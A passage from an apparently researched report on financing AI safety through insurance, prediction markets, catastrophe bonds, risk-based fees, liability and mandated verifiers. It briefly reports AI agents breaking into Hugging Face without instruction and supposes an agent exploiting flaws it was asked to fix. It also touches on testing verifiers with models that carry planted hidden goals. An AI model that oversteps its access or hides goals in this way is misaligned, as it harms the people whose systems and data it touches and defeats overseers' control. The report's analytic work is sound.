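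These sellers seldom name clients or report claims, so it is hard to tell how much business they do. UiPath and ElevenLabs hold AIUC's certificate, but a certificate alone doesn't show how much insurance a company has bought.

Rosanes also reported in August that there was no "admitted" product to replace the cover that the ISO clauses remove. An admitted insurer holds a state licence and generally files its prices and wording with the state. Firms can still buy cover from non-admitted insurers, but if one of those fails, the state's guarantee fund usually won't pay its claims.

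### How much cover frontier developers can buy

Cover of $50 million might protect a start-up, but frontier developers face much larger claims. In October 2025 Semafor reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though a person quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* said the figure was much lower. Anthropic had by then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright claim by authors, five times OpenAI's reported maximum. Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

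When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also disclosed that it had given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

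Anthropic's IPO warning about AI catastrophe risk is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, partly so that shareholders can't complain later that they weren't warned. It is better evidence that insurance cover is scarce, because Anthropic knows what insurers have offered it. The head of cyber insurance at Liberty called the warning "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*).

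Anthropic could pay many claims itself. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its funds at $131 billion, enough for 87 settlements the size of the one it reached with authors. But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so it can't treat all that money as a reserve.

### Insurers after the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human instruction. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that standard cyber policies were not written for such an event. Claims Journal reports that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording. Most are clarifying how existing policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. QBE, for example, says it will still pay when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident.

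An ordinary cyber policy would probably have covered Hugging Face, since an outsider broke into its systems. Coverage is less clear when a company's own agent does the damage using access the company gave it. If a firm lets an agent repair security flaws, and the agent exploits one and exposes customers' data, the firm suffers a loss, but there is no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start. Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, says cyber policies have the most difficulty with cases that lack a conventional attacker. He sells an alternative, but insurers acknowledge the difficulty too.

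Some insurers are discussing two narrower exclusions. One would exclude losses that occur at many companies at once because a shared AI model fails. The other would exclude losses from an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision.

The summer's incidents caused no reported damage, so insurers learned little from them about what a rogue agent might cost. Clearer policy wording should still help, because an insurer that knows it covers agents has a reason to price that risk. But clearer wording won't increase demand for safety products until insurers also ask for safeguards.

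### The dispute over whether insurers will reduce harm

Insurance law scholar Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that liability insurers probably won't price AI cover in ways that make firms safer. Their main evidence is cyber insurance, where insurers relied for years on questionnaires and had little idea which precautions worked. Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham had earlier written about the limits of insurers as regulators. Trout cites that work for examples of insurers that undercharged to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

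Liability insurers can also save money without preventing any accidents. Trout acknowledges that after some cyberattacks, insurers have provided lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because the findings could be used as evidence of negligence. The client may then never learn how to prevent the next attack.

An insurer might prefer lawyers to safeguards. In a hypothetical case, a client has a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident that does $10 million of harm to other people, and a 50 per cent chance of losing in court if one happens. The insurer therefore expects to pay $100,000 a year. Safeguards costing $40,000 would halve the chance of an accident, and lawyers costing $20,000 would halve the chance of losing in court. Either alone would save the insurer $50,000, so it hires the lawyers because they cost less. Its expected payout is now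 $50,000, so adding the safeguards would save only $25,000, which is less than they cost. Accidents remain as likely as before, and victims receive half as much compensation on average.

Trout proposes clearer liability. If a developer had to pay for certain disasters regardless of fault, lawyers would have much less to argue about, and the safeguards in this example would save the insurer $100,000 a year. Trout cites workers' compensation as a precedent. In the 1910s, American law made employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers' inspectors and engineers then worked to reduce them, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Factories also changed in other ways over those two decades, so, as with boilers, it's hard to say how much of the fall insurers caused.

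Trout has two further conditions, disclosure and scenario exercises. Disclosure should make it harder for insurers and clients to hide an incident than to prevent the next one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is a start, because it makes large developers report their safeguards to the government and protects whistleblowers. The federal terrorism insurance programme already requires scenario exercises. For AI, insurers might work out what they would owe if a popular model corrupted thousands of clients' records on the same day, which would probably reveal cover they didn't know they were providing.

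Both sides draw on cyber insurance. Trout points out that insurers now scan clients' systems, agree on some basic controls and make a profit. But insurers can profit by charging enough overall, without making any client safer. Trout argues that even crude prices help, because a company that deploys more AI pays a higher premium and so has a reason to slow down. With the amounts of cover now on sale, this effect would be tiny. If Anthropic bought $300 million of cover at a hypothetical 5 cents per dollar, it would pay $15 million a year, compared with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone.

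So far, ordinary insurers have mostly responded to AI with new definitions and exclusions, which fits Schwarcz and Wolff's prediction fairly well. Trout's argument is stronger for specialists such as AIUC, which require tests of a client's agents. Trout never predicted that insurers would do well unaided, and expects them to help least with faults that hurt paying customers, who can punish the firm by leaving. Trout expects them to help most with catastrophes that hurt strangers, but insurers least want to cover those risks.

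### Why insurers avoid catastrophes

Insurers can usually rely on only a few clients having accidents in any one year. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million because of AI. If the failures are independent, the insurer will average ten claims a year and receive more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years. It can therefore manage with about $20 million to pay a year's claims.

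If all 1,000 clients instead use the same model, and it fails for all of them or for none, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but once a century the insurer owes $1 billion, and it has to keep that much capital available. If capital costs 8 per cent a year, the clients must pay $80 million a year for it plus $10 million for claims, or $90,000 each. They would pay about $11,600 each if failures were independent. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said this kind of correlated loss is the one insurers can't afford.

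The worst losses from AI could exceed what insurers can pay, whatever premiums they charge. The world's cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to Munich Re. Covering all the damage from an attack like NotPetya in 2017, which Trout estimates cost about $10 billion worldwide, would take two-thirds of that. Trout puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion, more than a thousand times the size of the market.

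Silent cover may expose insurers to some of these losses anyway. Trout fears that they would withdraw after the first disaster, as they did from terrorism insurance after 2001, and leave businesses without cover they need.

A large developer that can't buy enough insurance would probably set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives. EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered a simpler version, setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Self-insurance avoids moral hazard because the developer still bears its own losses. But a captive is not independent enough to tell its parent to stop, and it gives developers no way to work together on shared problems. Smaller developers would have to go without cover or pay very high premiums.

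### A mutual or a compulsory pool

Trout would prefer the developers to form a non-profit mutual, like the one that insures American nuclear plants. Each member would pay a premium based on how risky its systems are and how much it uses them, and no member would control the board.

Suppose five developers each put $2 billion into a mutual insurer, and one of them causes a disaster that costs $8 billion. If they share the loss equally, each of the other four loses $1.6 billion because of a rival's accident. The members therefore have a good reason to inspect one another, charge careless members more and share the cost of safety research.

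Developers also have reasons not to join a mutual. One that considers itself careful won't want to pay for a reckless competitor, and members would have to reveal their secrets to an organisation that their rivals partly own. A strict mutual could also lose members to captive insurers, much as Fairbairn's boiler association lost business to a company that offered insurance. Competition law is less of an obstacle. Trout notes that American insurers are exempt from much of it, although the mutual couldn't arbitrarily refuse to admit an AI company.

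If no mutual forms, Trout proposes that the government require developers to carry catastrophe insurance and require insurers to provide it through a joint underwriting company, a pool like American Nuclear Insurers. Trout expects higher premiums and more hostile relations than in a mutual, but developers could not avoid the pool by going uninsured. Developers might form a mutual to avoid being forced into a pool.

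Trout wants any such requirement to apply only to a few major developers, focus on catastrophes and forbid captive insurers. Requiring every AI business to carry a small general policy would reach more companies, but it would mostly cover everyday failures, which customers and courts already discourage to some extent.

Even a $10 billion fund would cover only 0.2 per cent of the losses from a $5 trillion catastrophe. It would also add little to the financial incentives of a developer worth $800 billion, which already stands to lose 80 times as much. The main benefit would come from inspectors who have money at stake and no model to release, and from a premium that gives the developer's directors a second estimate of the danger. The money itself would matter more with a start-up worth $8 billion, because the fund would more than double what victims could hope to recover.

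## Bets, prediction markets and bonds that pay out on AI outcomes

Insurers avoid AI catastrophes partly because one disaster could cost them more than they own. Other people might take on some of that risk through a contract that pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens. The contract's price would also give buyers of safety products an estimate of the danger. Such a contract needs five things:

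1. People can observe whether the event has happened, and both sides trust whoever settles the contract.
2. Some people have a reason to take each side.
3. Both sides have a way to estimate the odds.
4. The money is still there at settlement, and still useful to the winner.
5. Nobody can profit by causing the event.

A contract that pays a farmer if too little rain falls at a nearby airport meets all five conditions. The airport has decades of rainfall records, the farmer wants money in a drought, an investor wants the farmer's premium, and neither can change how much rain falls, though somebody might tamper with the gauge. Contracts on AI usually fail at least one of the five.

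### Bets on human extinction

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win, so the sceptic has to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 2030 (Caplan, 2017). They can settle the bet by checking whether there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface.

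Suppose a sceptic pays a believer $10,000 now, and the believer repays a larger sum after five years if humanity survives. At 5 per cent interest a year, the $10,000 would have grown to about $12,760 in savings. A sceptic who sees no risk therefore expects to profit from any repayment above that. A believer who puts the chance of doom at 30 per cent expects to repay only 70 per cent of the time, and so breaks even at $12,760 divided by 0.7, or about $18,200. If the repayment is $15,000, each expects to come out more than $2,000 ahead. In general, for a stake X, an interest rate r, a term of t years and a believer's chance of doom p, both sides expect to gain when the repayment is between X(1 + r)ᵗ and X(1 + r)ᵗ ÷ (1 − p).

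The terms of the bet can reflect the believer's access to credit more than the believer's expectations. If the believer can borrow $10,000 from a bank at 8 per cent, the debt after five years is about $14,700, and nobody will collect it if the world has ended. The believer therefore has no reason to promise the sceptic more than $14,700 in return for $10,000 today, however likely doom seems.

The risk of non-payment can remove all the gains from a bet. A person who expects the world to end has little reason to save money to repay one. If the sceptic thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the believer won't pay even if humanity survives, the sceptic needs $18,200 to break even, which is the most the believer would offer.

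Collateral would protect the sceptic but would defeat the purpose of the bet. To guarantee $15,000 in five years, the believer would have to set aside about $11,750 now. That is more than the $10,000 the sceptic paid, so the believer would have less to spend before the expected catastrophe than without the bet.

Greg Colbourn, who has estimated about a 90 per cent chance that AGI leads to doom, faced these problems in a larger bet. In 2024 a donor to animal charities gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. If Colbourn or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 plus inflation to the donor or an organisation of the donor's choice. The donor put the chance of extinction at about 1 in 10 million a year, while Colbourn thought there was a roughly even chance that he would never have to pay.

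Doubling the money in less than four years amounts to about 21 per cent annual interest above inflation. If savings earn 5 per cent above inflation, the bet makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of extinction by the end of 2027 above 40 per cent. Critics told Colbourn he should have borrowed the money instead. He replied that banks had turned him down because his income was irregular. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10 per cent, but risked losing it if prices fell. His main motive was to show publicly that he meant what he said, so even this bet is a poor measure of the odds he believed in.

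Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000, but couldn't find a good way to guarantee payment. He had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. The donor relied on Colbourn's reputation instead, having calculated that the bet would be worthwhile if 60 per cent of the money arrived. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a smaller bet, in which Caplan paid Colbourn $250 for a promise of $500 plus inflation in 2030.

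Believers could instead bet on events that make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres, because if they won, they would expect to live long enough to spend the money. But such bets also reward people on the other side for blocking the moratorium. And if believers buy because the money would be more useful to them after a moratorium, the price will overstate the chance of one.

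People can also bet on something measurable. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay $5,000 if, by the end of 2044, it is plausible that AI has had dramatic effects, such as at least a fourfold rise in world output. Caplan also judges the outcome, which can work between two people who trust each other but not in a market of strangers.

### Prediction markets on AI incidents

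Prediction markets let strangers trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 25 cents means traders put the chance at roughly 25 per cent. A company that would lose $1 million in a major AI incident could in principle buy a million such contracts for $250,000 and receive $1 million if the incident happened.

Kalshi, one of the two largest prediction markets, has a contract on AI safety that pays if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses any AI research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* shows that by early June 2026 people had traded only about $5,000 of it, including $4 in the previous day. Gouker's (2026) *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* puts Kalshi's total trading in the third quarter of 2026 at about $142 billion, or roughly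 $5,000 every third of a second.

Some other AI contracts attract more money. By early November, traders had put $319,365 into *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* on Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival. Struct, which tracks Polymarket, counted $71,000 from 187 traders on whether ChatGPT would have an outage by the end of February. Both contracts are easier to settle than one about a disaster, though the outage contract depends on how OpenAI labels its own incidents.

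Most forecasts of serious harm use play money or no money. On the play-money site Manifold, 26 people had traded on *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which is about damage of more than $100 million in 2026, and they put the chance at 25 per cent. Another Manifold market, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, had 71 traders. It counts each death as $10 million, so a hundred deaths would be enough. While 2025 was still open, traders put the chance of such an incident at 25 per cent by the end of 2026 and 71 per cent by the end of 2030. In an older Metaculus forecast, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, 136 people put the chance of a similar disaster at 80 per cent. These forecasts are useful, but they come from few people, who have little to lose if they are wrong.

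Using real money wouldn't necessarily correct a long-range forecast. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* stood at 73 per cent. Suppose it were a real-money contract paying $1, with nine years left, and a trader thought the true chance was 60 per cent. Betting against it would cost 27 cents and return an average of 40 cents. At 5 per cent interest, 40 cents in nine years is worth about 26 cents today, so the trader wouldn't bet unless the market paid interest on the stake.

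Settlement is a larger problem. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* reproduces Kalshi's rules, which rely on The New York Times for verification. But a newspaper can report the facts without resolving what counts as a pause. If a company postpones one training run to improve its security while its other research continues, traders could reasonably disagree about whether that counts. If a hacker tricks an AI agent into wiping a hospital's records, they could also disagree about whether the agent caused the damage, since both contributed.

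Such disputes already arise over much simpler events. People traded over $47 million at Kalshi and over $10 million at Polymarket on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl, according to the law firm Steptoe. The rapper Cardi B danced on stage and mouthed the lyrics, but had no microphone. Polymarket counted this as a performance, while Kalshi interpreted its rules more narrowly. A staff member makes the decision at Kalshi, according to the column *Mantic Monday*. Polymarket's procedure is more complicated.

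A serious market on AI disasters would also need clear rules for outcomes involving death, because the worst disasters would kill people. The writer Molly White notes that platforms' rules on this differ. When Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was killed in 2026, Kalshi did not pay the full $1 on its contract about his leaving office, because its terms made an exception for death. PredictionDesk's *Kalshi faces Iran market backlash* covers the complaints that followed.

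A contract can avoid arguments over its outcome by using official figures. Kalshi has a contract on an economic shock from AI, with thresholds such as unemployment above 10 per cent and a fall of more than 30 per cent in the S&P 500 share index. Anyone can look those up, but a banking crisis could produce the same figures even if AI played no part.

A larger market would also make it more tempting to cause the event being bet on. In July 2026 Kalshi dropped planned contracts on airport flight cancellations. Fortune (2026) reported that people had worried about bettors causing trouble at airports, and that the flight-tracking service FlightAware had refused to let Kalshi use its data. Someone who spent $250,000 on AI disaster contracts at 25 cents each would make a $750,000 profit if a disaster followed, and an attacker with a capable AI agent might be able to cause one. Today's markets are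 too small to offer such a profit or to protect a business.

Employees of AI developers could profit with less effort by trading on what they know. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reports that companies are rushing to stop staff from betting with confidential information. Kalshi bars people with such information from trading its pause contract. This is fairer to other traders, but it excludes the people who know most about whether a pause is coming. On 10 October, Polymarket's traders saw a 40 per cent chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors this was too high to ignore. An outsider couldn't tell from the price alone whether traders had learned something or were guessing.

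### How catastrophe bonds pay, and where they came from

A catastrophe bond deals with the problem of payment by collecting the money in advance. Suppose an insurer wants $100 million of protection against a Florida hurricane. Investors put $100 million into a company set up only for this deal, which holds the money in safe assets. The insurer pays them perhaps 8 per cent a year, on top of the interest those assets earn. If a hurricane meets the bond's stated condition, called the trigger, within three years, the insurer gets the $100 million. Otherwise the investors get it back.

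Insurers began looking for something like this after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992. The storm cost them about $15 billion, and around a dozen failed. Many had based their prices on past claims, which were a poor guide to a rare storm hitting a coast full of new houses. A few specialist firms had begun simulating thousands of possible storms and estimating the damage from each. Within hours of Andrew's landfall, one of these firms, AIR, warned that losses could exceed $13 billion, far more than most of the industry expected, and insurers took the models seriously after that.

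The first attempt to trade this risk failed. In December 1992 the Chicago Board of Trade launched futures contracts linked to an index of insurers' catastrophe losses. Trading was thin, and in 1995 the exchange switched to options based on a better index from Property Claim Services, a firm that estimates the industry's losses after each disaster. Few people traded those either, and they had disappeared by about 2000. An insurer could lose heavily in a storm that barely moved the index, so the contracts were unreliable protection. Also, few investors understood the risk well enough to sell protection against it.

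Bonds did better because the seller could fit them to one insurer's needs, and a modelling firm could give investors an estimate of the odds. In 1997 USAA, which insures American military families, raised $477 million with a hurricane bond. By 2025 investors held more than $50 billion in catastrophe bonds.

The bonds have also had failures. Four lost value in 2008 because they relied on the bank Lehman Brothers to guarantee their collateral. Later bonds mostly kept the collateral in safer assets, such as funds that hold US government debt. A bond can also fail to pay after a real disaster if its trigger conditions aren't met. Jamaica had a $150 million bond whose payout depended on a storm's position and air pressure. Hurricane Beryl did serious damage in July 2024 without meeting the conditions, so the bond paid nothing. Hurricane Melissa met them in October 2025, and the bond paid in full.

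Cyberattacks are a closer comparison for AI. The insurer Beazley arranged the first cyber catastrophe bond, for $45 million, in January 2023, some 25 years after the first cyber insurance. By the end of 2023, four larger deals had raised about $400 million more. Insurers had claims data by then, and modelling firms had begun to simulate attacks that hit thousands of companies at once.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI

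AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that frontier developers issue such bonds to cover large AI disasters. AI Frontiers discloses that co-author Daniel Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he could gain from such a market. The proposal estimates that investors would lose an average of 2 per cent of their money a year. Because the risk is new and uncertain, they would want four to six times that amount on top, bringing the yearly cost to 10 to 14 per cent of the cover. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could together buy about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The proposal suggests the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

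Even $500 million is only a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors. Developers also have little financial reason to buy. A company with over $100 billion could set aside $100 million of its own money instead of paying investors $10 million or more a year to cover an expected loss of $2 million. According to the proposal, a government might have to make the bonds compulsory.

It proposes to improve safety mainly through a "Catastrophic Risk Index", in which independent assessors would rate each developer and riskier developers would pay investors more. Suppose the safest developer paid 10 per cent of its cover each year and the riskiest paid 14 per cent. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year by moving from the riskiest rating to the safest. That could pay for an audit or some monitoring, but it wouldn't persuade any developer to delay a major release.

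The hardest part is the trigger. AI Frontiers compares three kinds:

| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court award | A developer has to pay $200 million in damages | Follows actual liability | Victims may wait years |
| Measured event | An AI system gains control of resources above a set limit | Pays quickly | It is hard to choose an event that reliably indicates a disaster |
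| Industry losses | AI causes $5 billion of losses in a year | Avoids disputes about which company was at fault | A careful developer shares the cost of a careless one |

The proposal suggests combining them, so that money would be set aside when a measured event occurred and a court would later decide whether to release it. A reader replying to AI Frontiers objected that an AI system might control a fund held in a human's name, and that somebody would still have to decide which losses AI had caused.

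*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes bonds for harm from today's AI systems, with yields that depend on how harmful and how predictable each system is expected to be. Developers would write their own triggers, and the proposal relies on investors to demand higher yields when a trigger is weak or vague. Vague triggers probably would worry investors, but a trigger so narrow that it almost never pays out benefits them, because they keep their money. The developer would save money too, since the paper's own model implies a lower yield when a payout is less likely. The people harmed have no part in the negotiation, so an outside body would need to set a minimum standard for triggers.

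Investors also like hurricane bonds because storms seldom affect the stock market, whereas an AI disaster would probably hit technology shares just when the bond lost its value. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could offset this by betting against those shares, though that costs money and would presumably raise the yield they ask for. The proposal also argues that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would be a sign that the danger is greater than developers assume. It could equally mean that investors didn't trust the trigger.

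### A government fee based on expert estimates

No bond or bet can compensate people for a disaster that leaves nobody to pay or be paid. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, therefore proposes charging developers beforehand. Under the AI Disaster Insurance Program, developers would pay the government a fee, based on estimated risk, each time they trained a model above a certain size. The government would cover claims from a disaster, but for disasters that nobody could survive or pay for, the fee would work as a tax on risky training.

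The $800 billion developer in the earlier example wouldn't spend $200 million a year to halve its 1-in-10,000 risk of a $5 trillion disaster. If it trains one such model a year and pays a fee equal to the expected harm, it owes $500 million a year. The safety measure would then cut its fee by $250 million and be worth buying. But the developer has to convince whoever sets the fee that the measure works. If they believe it cuts the risk by only a fifth, the fee falls by $100 million, which is less than the measure costs, and the developer doesn't buy it.

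Trout would have a government agency estimate how bad each disaster would be and survey experts, including the developers, about how likely it is. No one can check most answers against events, so Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which they give their own answer and predict what others will answer. They earn more for answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

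Suppose respondents predict on average that 20 per cent of them will call a risk "high", and 35 per cent do. The score for that answer is the natural logarithm of 35 ÷ 20, or about 0.56. "Low" gets 65 per cent instead of the predicted 80, so its score is about −0.21. This scoring rule encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will usually expect more people to share that view than the group predicts, and so expects to earn the most by reporting it.

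Developers would have a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests paying much more for good answers, or ignoring a developer's estimate when setting that developer's fee. Under the second rule, a developer's estimate could still raise its competitors' fees, so an agreement among developers to understate the risk would be hard to sustain. Most respondents would be independent experts, and the government would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

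The fees would help pay for safety research, with a public top-up that favours projects several developers support. The formula, called quadratic financing, gives a project the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which $12 million is public money, whereas a project that gets $4 million from a single developer receives no top-up. This would make developers more willing to fund research that also helps their rivals, though Trout notes that they could cheat by backing one another's projects.

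Asking experts is an improvement on how the US government set the fee it charged nuclear operators for its guarantee. That fee depended only on a plant's maximum power, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one. But the Truth Serum can only reveal what experts believe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that there is no scientific way to set the odds of AI killing humanity, and that one researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, puts them at 99 per cent or more. When experts disagree, the fee can depend heavily on how their estimates are averaged. If half put the chance of a $5 trillion disaster at 1 in 1,000 and half at 1 in 100,000, the ordinary average gives a fee of about $2.5 billion. The geometric mean, which is less sensitive to high estimates, gives $500 million.

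Trout acknowledges that the survey method and the funding formula need more testing. The proposal also needs a law, unlike a bet, which two people can agree on by email. But the proposal can put a price on dangers for which no private contract could be settled.

### Which AI outcomes can carry a contract

These entries are judgments based on the five conditions.

| Outcome | Main obstacle | What could work |
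|---|---|---|
| Large insured losses from an AI failure | Agreeing that AI was the cause | Catastrophe bonds, once a trusted loss index exists |
| A court award against a developer | Years of delay | Catastrophe bonds |
| A developer pausing its training | Insiders know first and can decide the outcome | Small prediction markets |
| An AI system escaping human control without much damage | No agreed definition | Forecasts without large stakes |
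| A hidden goal in a model that has done no harm | Nobody can reliably observe it | A fee based on expert estimates |
| Human extinction | The winner can't use the money | A fee, or small bets between people who trust each other |

A market for trading AI risk should probably start with a loss index rather than a bond. Hurricane bonds depended on some firms to model storms and others to add up the damage. For AI, a neutral body could collect claims data from insurers, publish rules for deciding when AI caused a loss, and report a yearly total. Insurers could use those figures to set premiums even if nobody issued a bond.

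## Creating demand through liability, mandates, procurement and purchase commitments

Putting a price on risk helps a safety company only if somebody buys its product. Governments and large customers can create this demand in four main ways. They can make firms pay for harm, require them to buy safety products, refuse to deal with suppliers that lack proof of safety, or promise to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet.

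The developer worth $800 billion from the earlier example won't spend $200 million a year on a measure worth $250 million to society, because the measure saves the firm at most $40 million. To change that decision, a tool such as liability or a purchase commitment has to make up the remaining $160 million.

### Liability

Liability gives firms a reason to buy safety products by making them pay for accidents those products could have prevented. Most claims rest on negligence, so the victim must show that the firm failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the firm pays no matter how careful it was.

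Suppose a company's agents have a 4 per cent chance each year of doing $5 million of damage to strangers, and a $60,000 monitor would halve that chance. Under strict liability, the monitor cuts the company's expected damages by $100,000 a year, so the company buys one. Under negligence, if judges consider a firm without a monitor careless, the company can avoid an average bill of $200,000 a year by buying one. If monitors are so new that no judge expects them, the company owes nothing either way, so it doesn't buy one.

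Courts can hold companies liable for lacking a safety device that most of their industry hasn't adopted. In March 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, which would have picked up the storm warnings, and most tug owners didn't supply one. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of the two tugs liable in *The T.J. Hooper*, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. But the court could expect tugs to carry radios only because shops already sold them.

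Under strict liability, judges don't have to decide how much care is enough, but the victim still has to prove that the AI system caused the harm. American courts apply strict liability to some defective products and to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, but how far either category covers AI is unsettled. A revised EU directive gave member states until 9 December 2026 to bring software under strict product liability, though mainly for injuries, damaged property and lost private data.

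Liability costs the government little, but lawsuits can take years, and a firm can't pay more in damages than its assets are worth. Even if courts always held the $800 billion developer liable, the developer wouldn't buy the safety measure.

In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts get round this by adding punitive damages when a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe. In the example, the developer ignores $420 million a year of expected harm because it could never pay for it. If it also has a 10 per cent chance each year of a smaller accident with the same cause, $4.2 billion in punitive damages for that accident would make up the difference. This works only if small accidents come first and courts can estimate how bad they might have been. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If the smaller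 accident did $100 million of harm, $4.2 billion would be 42 times the compensation.

### Mandates

A mandate requires firms to buy something, such as a yearly audit or an insurance policy. It can influence even a firm that couldn't pay the damages from a catastrophe, because the penalty for not complying applies before any harm occurs.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would create two purchase requirements for large AI developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need a yearly independent audit of its compliance. One with $10 billion of AI spending and revenue above $5 billion would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would judge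 whether the developer's precautions against catastrophe were adequate, and could see the developer's confidential records at any time.

The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million a year. If a law with that penalty required the $200 million safety measure, the developer would save $160 million, before any penalty, by refusing. It would comply only if it thought the chance of paying the full penalty was above 44 per cent.

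The number of buyers a mandate creates depends on its threshold. An earlier draft of the bill covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July version required only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue to use IVOs, which spared smaller developers but left IVOs with only a handful of customers. Safe Superintelligence would have been exempt however dangerous its models became, because it sells nothing and so has no revenue.

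A mandate also needs an agreed way to tell whether a firm has complied. The July bill defined adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that, and a developer would have good reason to hire the more lenient one.

### Regulatory markets and lenient verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a mandate for cases where officials know what result they want but not how to get it. (Clark works for Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate.) The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one and switch. Since every licensed regulator has to achieve the same outcome, they should compete on cost and efficiency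 instead of leniency.

For frontier models, Hadfield and Clark give the example of testing whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons:

1. Government announces when it will license testing companies, and a date by which developers must hire one.
2. A group of experts assesses applicants against a general principle, such as whether their tests justify high confidence that a model is safe from this kind of misuse.
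3. The experts review the licensed companies often, and replace the general principle with more specific measures as they learn.

Guaranteed customers should then attract investors and donors to the testing companies.

Hadfield and Clark accept that verifiers could compete to be lenient, because the companies they check also choose and pay them. But they argue that government can suspend or revoke verifiers' licences, that verifiers have a reason to expose rivals who cheat, and that it is easier to watch five or ten verifiers than a thousand companies. They admit that none of this works if government neglects its part. For example, before the 2008 financial crisis, American credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and little liability for their mistakes, and the FAA's oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes was badly underfunded.

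The reply is convincing where government can count failures. If self-driving cars approved by one verifier crash twice as often as those approved by another, officials will notice within a year or two. Catastrophes are too rare for officials to compare verifiers this way. If a lax verifier let a developer's yearly risk of catastrophe rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, officials would probably not notice for thousands of years.

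Officials would therefore have to test the verifiers directly. Hadfield and Clark suggest that government could try to break into drone software to check a regulator's procedures. For AI models, the licensing body could give each verifier a model with a hidden goal planted in it and suspend any verifier that misses the goal. This would show whether a verifier can find such a goal, though not whether it would report one in a paying client's model.

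Verifiers would also have few customers. If eight developers had to hire a verifier and three verifiers shared them, each verifier would have two or three clients, and losing one could cost it a third to a half of its income. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies would be too few to sustain competition between verifiers, and suggest that an international market would support more verifiers. But there are few frontier developers even worldwide.

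### The American bills and the European rules

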